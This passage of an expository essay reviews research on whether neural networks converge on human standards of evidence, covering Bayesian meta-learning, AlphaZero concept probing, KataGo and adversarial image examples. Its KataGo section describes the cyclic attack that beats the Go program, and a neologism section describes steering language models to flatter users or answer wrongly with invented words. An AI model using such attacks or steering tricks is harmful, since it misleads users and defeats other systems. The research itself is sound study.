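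Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so the researchers also compared the predictors' internal states with those of the Bayesian agent. They trained a second network to translate each predictor's memory states into the Bayesian agent's states. When the Bayesian agent started from a translated state, its output almost exactly matched the predictor's. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the predictors store more than they need. The Bayesian agent has one state for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but a predictor may have two, because nothing in its training rewards a compact memory.

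The match between states is weaker evidence than it looks. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network tends to retain some information about all its past inputs. The match between outputs is stronger evidence.

### Belief states inside transformers

Mikulik and colleagues used recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from step to step. Most language models are transformers, which instead look back over the earlier text at each step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether small transformers also track something like a Bayesian's probabilities.

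One of the paper's examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment doesn't know which step comes next. The observer's *belief state* is the probability they assign to each step coming next. At the start, each step has probability one third, so 0 and 1 are equally likely to appear. After the observer sees 0 and then 1, the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones, because in the second case the observer knows that 0 and then 1 will follow the random digit.

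For the main experiment, the researchers used a machine with three hidden steps and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and recorded its internal activity as a list of 64 numbers at each position. They then fitted a linear formula to convert those numbers into the correct belief state. The formula reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the fit was not an artefact of the method.

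A second machine prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but followed the distances between next-digit predictions much less closely (0.31). So the transformer kept information that it would need only later, although it was scored during training on one digit at a time.

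Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same sequences, so the data can't determine which one produced them. Two belief states need to be distinct only if they lead to different expectations about the future. Independent learners could converge on these distinctions, but the distinctions don't identify the hidden mechanism. The experiments were tiny, with at most five hidden steps and three symbols. They showed that the transformer represents the beliefs, but not whether it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule.

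### Tests of Bayesian consistency in language models

A language model also trains on a logarithmic penalty, and its training text contains many kinds of small prediction problems, so one might expect it to update like a Bayesian when it sees examples in its prompt. But nobody chose those problems to teach it a particular prior. Ortega and colleagues warn that when meta-learning arises on its own like this, it is hard to control what the system learns.

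Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea with a requirement called the *martingale property*. Roughly, a learner can't gain information from data that it has made up itself. Take the learner that has seen seven heads in ten tosses and predicts heads with probability 8/12. It might imagine an eleventh toss. With probability 8/12 it imagines heads, and its next prediction rises to 9/13. With probability 4/12 it imagines tails, and its next prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

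(8/12 × 9/13) + (4/12 × 8/13) = 104/156 = 8/12

which is where it started. If a learner's predictions drift on average as it imagines more tosses, it isn't updating as a Bayesian would on tosses whose order doesn't matter. The paper gives the example of a drug company that, halfway through a trial, has a language model fill in the results of the remaining patients to help it decide whether to stop early. If the property fails, the forecast can depend on which missing patient the model fills in first.

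The researchers gave the models 50 coin tosses, had them generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with a Bayesian model. With 25 generated tosses, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly passed, while GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. There were more failures with 100. In a test with draws from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian model in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a simple diagnosis task in words.

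These results count against the claim that language models are Bayesian reasoners in general. They count less against the argument about meta-learning, which predicts the Bayesian answer only for the mixture of tasks in the training data. People write text in order, and the pattern in a list of coin tosses on a web page may well change partway through. A model that had learned this would fail the test even if it gave the Bayesian answer for its training data. Small errors also add up. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss will do so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues rely mainly on short runs and discard outliers.

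### Teaching language models to imitate a Bayesian

Falck and colleagues suggested that further training might make language models more Bayesian. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their task, the model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. There are 624 possible customers, few enough for a Bayesian program to calculate the exact probability of each after every round.

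The Bayesian program recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. (The models are old by now, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.)

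The researchers then trained three smaller models on example conversations, in two versions. In one, an "oracle" that knew the customer's preferences always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian program made its best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. These were the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Training | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
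|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Training on Bayesian guesses worked better than training on correct answers, perhaps because the guesses leave out noise. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the model can't yet know. By the earlier derivation, a model trained on enough correct answers under a logarithmic penalty should still end up with the Bayesian probabilities, but here there were only ten conversations per customer.

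All the training conversations were about flights, so the last two columns show how well the skill transferred. It carried over to hotels, where the problem has the same structure, and to real products in a simulated web shop, where nobody could write an exact Bayesian program. For Gemma, Bayesian teaching added 39 points on flights, 29 on hotels and 19 on shopping, though models trained directly on shopping did better on that task. For Qwen, the oracle's answers alone produced 23 of the 26 points gained on shopping, so most of that gain may come simply from learning to pay attention to what the customer chose.

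With 500 real people as customers, the models taught by the Bayesian program again beat those taught by the oracle. They even beat the Bayesian program itself, which assumed that customers always act on their preferences. The untrained models also did well, because many people want the same things, but they didn't improve from round to round. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, team members van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) mention the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option as a typical shortcut.

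They also suggest that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained models to check this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. Their work also bears on the question that Shai and colleagues left open. The Gemma model taught by the Bayesian program agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the one taught by the oracle. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice.

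The researchers could also read estimates of the customer's preferences from the model's middle layers. Inserting a different belief about the customer into those layers shifted the recommendations, so the model uses these estimates to some extent, though no single layer or position accounted for the whole effect. Inserting the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-taught model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-taught model's. The oracle-taught model had apparently learned worse beliefs and also made less use of the ones it had. These tests were run on the flight task, and for that task "internalised" is partly right.

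The taught models can also put some of this into words. Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate a customer's preferences, such as the preference for price, on a scale from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave directly. A person could therefore read the models' beliefs and apply the decision rule by hand.

### Convergence on a known optimum

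Bayesian teaching is transfer, since people worked out the standard and gave the models examples of it. The coin predictors had no such examples, so they started from scratch in the sense used here. Networks with different starting points arrived at a standard that people had already worked out mathematically and can state, use and endorse.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that principles of rationality may emerge from a system's interaction with its environment and need not exist beforehand. This is true of the network, which has no such principle before training. But the designers' choice of tasks and penalty had already determined which predictor would be best.

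What the network learns depends on the penalty as much as on the tasks. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the network's prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After seven heads in ten tosses of a coin from the uniform collection, the average penalty would be 0.44 for predicting 8/12 but only 0.33 for predicting heads with certainty. The same network, trained on the same coins, would then learn to predict heads with certainty whenever heads was more likely than not. Independent networks would presumably converge on this too, but nobody should accept such a prediction as a measure of how strong the evidence is.

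Researchers recognised Bayes' rule in these networks because they knew what to look for. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks whose optimal solution could be calculated, and Shai and colleagues computed the fractal before they searched for it. Most questions people argue about, such as whether an old letter is a forgery, have no agreed set of training tasks and no exact answer to check a network against.

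## AlphaZero: standards of chess judgement learned without human games

Chess falls between the examples of the coin tosses and the old letter. Nobody can calculate the true value of most chess positions, so researchers can't check a network's judgements of them against exact answers, but the rules unambiguously determine the result of every game. Players have also spent centuries working out which features of a position are good reasons to expect a win, so researchers have a detailed human standard to compare with a machine's.

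AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without using any records of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced it along with versions for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of chess, a way of representing the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, a neural network design, and a procedure for searching through future moves. They also set its goal by scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They gave it no examples of good play and no records of past games.

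The network takes in a position and outputs two things. One is a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. The other is a list p that gives each move a probability, and so expresses a preference over moves. The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

1. In the current position, the search procedure tries out many lines of play. It favours moves that have a high probability in p, that lead to positions with a high v, and that it has not tried often.
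2. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These counts, turned into fractions, form a second list of probabilities, π, and the program uses π to pick its move.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, using positions from recent games. The next games use the adjusted network.

The improvement comes from the second step. The network may rate a move highly even though it loses the queen two turns later, but a search that looks two turns ahead will find the loss, and π will give the move little weight. Training then adjusts the network to predict immediately what the search found by examining hundreds of lines, so the next search starts from better predictions.

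### The loss function, term by term

For each position, the algorithm in step 4 tries to lower this penalty:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted value and the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. For a value of 0.9 it would have been 0.01. Suppose positions of a certain kind lead to a win 60% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 10%. The average result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Predicting 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.45, and predicting a certain win gives 0.70. The squared penalty therefore rewards predicting the true average, much as the logarithmic penalty did for the coins.

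The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. (The dot means we multiply each entry of π by the matching entry of log p and add the results.) The term is the average logarithmic penalty from the coin tosses, with the search's probabilities in place of the frequencies of heads and tails, so it is lowest when p matches π.

In the third term, θ stands for all of the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The term penalizes large weights, with a strength set by the constant c, so training keeps weights small unless larger ones improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. It works like a weak prior, and it is one of the few preferences about the form of the answer that people wrote into the loss.

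Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength must have come from good judgement about which positions to examine.

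### In what sense an evaluation is a standard of evidence

The 2016 version of Stockfish also gave each position a value, using a formula that people had written. It measured features such as the pieces on each side, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a weight and added them up. Anyone reading the program could see what counted as a reason to expect a win and how much it counted, so the formula was an explicit standard of evidence for claims like "White is winning".

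AlphaZero's network does the same job. Its v goes up when some features of a position change and stays the same when others do, so it also determines which features count as reasons and how strong they are. But nobody wrote this standard down, and it exists only as millions of weights. The acceptance threshold from the drug trial has no close counterpart here, because a player needs only a ranking to pick a move and doesn't have to declare a position won.

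The average result that v estimates also comes from AlphaZero's games against itself. A feature counts as a reason to expect a win if it tends to occur with winning in those games, which may not cover everything an opponent could do.

### Searching the network for human concepts

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether AlphaZero's standard resembled ours. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. "Has both bishops", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both and 0 otherwise. They took the more complicated concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 others themselves.

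For each concept, the researchers trained *linear probes*. A layer of the network represents a position as 16,384 numbers, and a linear probe multiplies these by weights, adds them up and predicts the concept from the total. The training procedure pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, which limits how much chess the probe can compute by itself. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They also ran probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and with random numbers in place of the concept. If a probe does well on the trained network and badly in these three cases, training the network must have made the concept easier to read from its layers.

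Many probes passed this test. Probes of the middle layers could detect whether the player to move was in check, could capture the enemy queen or faced checkmate on the next move. They could also predict Stockfish's overall score for a position fairly well. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find or missing, though the preprint suggests that the limit on the probe's weights may partly explain this.

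The team saved copies of the network throughout a training run of a million steps, so they could see when each concept appeared. For many concepts, the probes found very little until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. When the researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's v from Stockfish's concepts, the number and quality of pieces on each side began to matter around step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed from step 32,000. The relative worth of a pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen settled near the values in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these measurements, compared games between the saved versions and described the concepts appearing in much the same order. He thought the version from step 32,000 understood the worth of the pieces and the version from step 64,000 understood king safety better.

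So AlphaZero arrived at a good part of the human standard of chess judgement, and a second training run produced the concepts in much the same way. Because AlphaZero had no human games to copy, this is better evidence of convergence than the matching representations of networks trained on human text and pictures.

The convergence did not extend to every choice. In the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, Black can reply on the third move with a small pawn move or with a knight move known as the Berlin defence. Of four training runs, two gave the pawn move a probability of more than 85% and the other two gave the Berlin about 90%. Opening theorists see little difference between the two moves, so each run seems to have settled on one at random. People took much longer than AlphaZero to treat the moves as near equals, and for a long time they thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black.

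### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that AlphaZero contains the information in a form a simple formula can read, but not that AlphaZero uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that their method finds correlations, not causes, and that a probe may be picking up something that merely accompanies the human concept in the positions tested. For example, a probe for "the king is safe" might be measuring how many pawns stand in front of the king. In ordinary games the two could be almost impossible to tell apart, like green and grue before 2030.

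The probes' worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions where they predicted too high a score for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search resolves such captures before it applies its evaluation, so its evaluation doesn't have to allow for them, while AlphaZero's network apparently does. This difference reflects how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation rather than how they value queens.

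The match with human concepts can also weaken as play improves. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero learned, then somewhat less accurate as it became very strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop across the layers of a single network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, whose representations the researchers describe as alien.

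McGrath and colleagues also saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The fading therefore may not show that AlphaZero's conclusions are alien to people, since a person who has added up a restaurant bill may also remember only the total.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

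Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ones that nobody has. They began with the search. In a given position, AlphaZero picks one line of play and rejects others, and the researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice. They represented it as a list of numbers v (a different v from the value above), which gives any position a score. To get the score, multiply each number in v by the corresponding number in the network's representation of the position and add up the results. The list had to meet two requirements:

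- At each step, the position in the chosen line must score higher than the position in the rejected line.
- Subject to that, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v must be as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers. The chosen line passes through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and the rejected line through (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 0). At each step, the first number is the same in both lines. The third is lower in the chosen line at the first step and higher at the second. Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times, so v has its weight on the second number, and whatever that number measures is the candidate concept. If AlphaZero picked its line to prevent something, the first requirement is reversed.

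This produces many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. The first filter was for novelty. They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and counted how many independent directions the network's representations of each set spanned. The representations of AlphaZero's games spanned more directions in two late layers, so there was room for concepts that human games don't contain. The researchers kept a candidate only if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games.

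The second filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrated a candidate concept and showed them to a student network that did not have it. If the concept was real and useful, the student should get better at such positions faster than it would with examples chosen for a random list of numbers. The researchers discarded candidates that failed this test.

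Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which had three phases. The grandmasters first solved puzzles that required the concepts, then studied similar puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new ones. No one explained the concepts in words.

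In one example position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece there with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

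All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often after studying the examples than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

This result is encouraging but fragile. Each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, so one more correct answer raises a score by six to eight percentage points. Still, luck alone does not explain the whole result very well. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and nobody had learned anything, each player would be as likely to do worse the second time as better, and all four would improve less than one time in sixteen. The larger problem is that the study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, not with a control group of grandmasters who practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The players may have improved without learning any new concept, because they had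 warmed up or noticed that the obvious move was usually wrong.

The filters also limit what we can conclude. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the test reveals little about the rest of what AlphaZero learned. The novelty filter compared games, so it may have counted as new some ideas that grandmasters know but rarely get to play. Schut and colleagues report that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero weights the concepts differently. If so, the grandmasters mainly learned to give familiar kinds of evidence different weight, rather than to recognize a new kind.

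The grades of "meaningful" introduced earlier started with stating a standard and went on to using it, but the players could apply the concept to some new positions even though the researchers found it hard to put into words without oversimplifying. The researchers describe the concept behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. Chess players often learn from each other without a precise statement of the concept, and experienced doctors presumably do too. Researchers have also taught people to see what a classifier of retinal images uses.

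### New words for machine concepts

People could invent names for concepts that have none. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and that new words would let each refer to the other's. It adds that new words reduce confirmation bias. A familiar word such as "safety" has associations that may not apply to what the machine has learned.

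Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with language models. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word, gave the model examples of the behaviour the word should stand for, and adjusted only that word's numbers. The new words could make a model flatter the user, give wrong answers or answer briefly.

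The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. Its definition of the word for wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can give a plausible definition that is unrelated to how it uses the word, so the researchers tested the definitions by putting them into the prompt and checking whether they had the intended effect.

Some of the definitions contained *machine-only synonyms*, words that a person would see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that one model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question did make the answers much shorter, an effect no English speaker would have guessed. As with the rule about drug trials that enrolled their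 patients in the spring, anyone can use the phrase, but knowing that it works doesn't tell us why.

In the examples above, people also chose the concept and supplied the illustrations, so concepts passed mainly from people to the machine. Naming something like AlphaZero's queen manoeuvre would be a harder test, because researchers would first have to find the concept and then check whether people who learned the word could recognise new cases.

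### KataGo's losing positions

The grandmasters scored a point when they agreed with AlphaZero, which makes sense only if AlphaZero is right. In chess it usually is, at least compared with people. But a program can win nearly all its games and still have a serious mistake in how it evaluates positions. Researchers found such a mistake in KataGo, a Go program that also learned by playing itself and is much stronger than any human player.

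*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. Its best-known strategy is the *cyclic attack*. The program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo plays as if it were safe. Giving KataGo more thinking time does not reliably prevent this. The attack could win even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions for each move.

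The way such programs train may explain this. A self-taught program learns to predict the average result of games against itself. If neither side in those games tries to surround a large ring of stones, training does little to correct a wrong value for such positions. The error doesn't show in the program's results until an opponent steers the game into one of them.

People understood this flaw better than they understand most of what KataGo does well. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly, without a computer's help. This transfer from machine to human had a clearer outcome than the one in the grandmaster study, because winning a game doesn't depend on anyone's choice of puzzles. Several separately built programs also had the same flaw, which counts against treating convergence as a sign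 of truth.

KataGo's developer responded by adding games with such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks as well, but another cyclic attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. Both rates are lower than the original attack achieved, so the extra training made the attack harder.

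The later attacks used rings of other sizes, with different patterns of stones inside them. The patterns hardly affect the best move, and people can handle all of these positions easily. A person who understands why a surrounded ring is in danger can apply the reason to a ring of any shape, but KataGo seems to have learned little beyond the particular rings in its training games.

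## Image classifiers that rely on evidence people cannot see

KataGo's mistakes were easy for people to understand once someone had found them. Image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck", also make mistakes that no person would make. But some of these mistakes seem to come from relying on real evidence that people can't see.

Researchers can make image classifiers fail with *adversarial examples*, pictures altered slightly to fool a network. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but labels it "gibbon" after a change too faint for people to notice. An altered picture that fools one network often gets the same wrong label from others trained on different data. Random quirks of the training pictures are therefore an unlikely explanation, because different sets of pictures would hardly share the same quirks.

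### How a feature can predict well and still be fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different explanation. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

- A feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right label.
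- It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to every picture.
- It is *non-robust* if it is useful on ordinary pictures but does not survive the attacker.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than a neutral grey in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs, but it also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single pixel is then almost useless as evidence and gives the right answer 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels divides the standard deviation by 100, the square root of 10,000, which reduces it to 0.01 units. The 0.02 difference from grey is now two standard deviations, so the average brightness gives the right answer 97.7% of the time.

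An attacker can ruin this feature by darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04 units. Nobody would notice the change, which is a twenty-fifth of the random variation, but it moves the expected average from 0.02 to −0.02, so the feature gives the right answer only 2.3% of the time. To hide the cat's ears, the attacker would have to change the picture visibly.

### Training on labels that look wrong

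Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain features of this kind. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They chose a new label for each training picture.
3. They altered each picture slightly so that the classifier would give it the new label.
4. They trained a second classifier on the altered pictures with the new labels.
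5. They tested the second classifier on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

To a person, the second classifier's training set looks like nonsense, because a picture that is obviously a dog may have the label "cat". In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random, so a few were correct by luck. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat", and every label looked wrong. These are the results on ordinary pictures from two collections, in per cent correct:

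| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. A classifier that had learned only the visible shapes in the last row's training pictures would call dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and whatever it learned must also be present in ordinary pictures.

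The researchers also built a training set that mostly contained the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was much harder to fool.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it favors ears no more than any other feature that predicts equally well. We call the classifier's label for the altered panda a mistake because, as Quine would expect, we have our own sense of which pictures are similar. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations of its labels to be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

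If this explanation is right, different networks can learn to rely on the same evidence, even when it means nothing to people. The altered pictures also fooled networks of other designs, and the designs that learned best from the relabelled pictures were the easiest to fool. People supplied the pictures and the original labels but didn't tell the networks which features to use.

### Real evidence or artefact?

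An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the first classifier had learned from correct labels, so its knowledge might have leaked into the second one through the alterations. Eric Wallace raised this objection, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Ilyas and colleagues conceded that knowledge had leaked but replied that only non-robust features could have been passed on this way. The reply seems sufficient, especially for the version with the fixed rule, where the visible features pointed to the wrong label.

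A second objection is that some adversarial examples merely exploit defects in one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful non-robust features exist, not that these features explain every attack.

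Buckner argues that a pattern can be an *artefact*, a systematic product of the way an instrument interacts with the world, rather than a fact about the world or random noise. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed. An artefact can therefore be good evidence, but it is easy to misread until we know what causes it.

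Whether an artefact is helpful also depends on the question. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves they add. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help locate the beat, but reading the heart's voltage from it to calibrate a pacemaker could cause a serious error.

Buckner leaves open that some non-robust features may be real patterns rather than artefacts. Many birds, for example, see colours that most people can't, and those colours are real patterns in the plumage. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data. A feature that turns up under all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

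Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and applied four learning methods to them. One method learned from labels, and the other three learned without them by matching different views of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. The non-robust features gave as little as 31%, depending on the method.

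Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their results are good evidence that not every learner would find these features, but weaker evidence that the features are unreal, because a method that learns without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern that is useful only for separating the labels. The average brightness in the made-up example would still predict "cat" 97.7% of the time, even if a program trained to fill in hidden patches did not use it.

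Another explanation is that attacks exploit the way networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This is normally harmless because few features are active at once. But if an attacker changes 200 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.05, each change adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 1. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, the researchers could test only whether this training reduced overlap, and only indirectly.

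On this view, the faint alterations mix traces of useful features, which could explain why a second classifier learns from them. The mixing would be an artefact in Buckner's sense, although the traces are real.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two explanations with an artificial network that had to reproduce 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After training against attacks, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The set-up made this result very likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the permitted size of an attack depended on the whole input. At one setting, an attack could be roughly five times the size of a weak feature. As Gorton and Lewis say, the field has no agreed explanation of adversarial examples.

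Researchers also dispute whether people are blind to this evidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which labels a machine would give to such images, and the participants did well above chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and possible answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that even subtle alterations influence people. That would make the boundary between evidence people can and cannot see less sharp, but a person whose guess shifts slightly still can't say what caused the shift.

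### Sex from retinas and race from X-rays

Networks have found unexpected evidence in ordinary medical images as well as in artificial adversarial examples. For *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that they would rate a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs reveal a patient's sex.

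In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. To find the cue the networks used, the researchers tested body-mass index and the pattern of diseases, but these predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61, so neither could explain the result by itself. The networks also kept much of their ability when the researchers limited them to one region of the image or removed the fine or the coarse detail.

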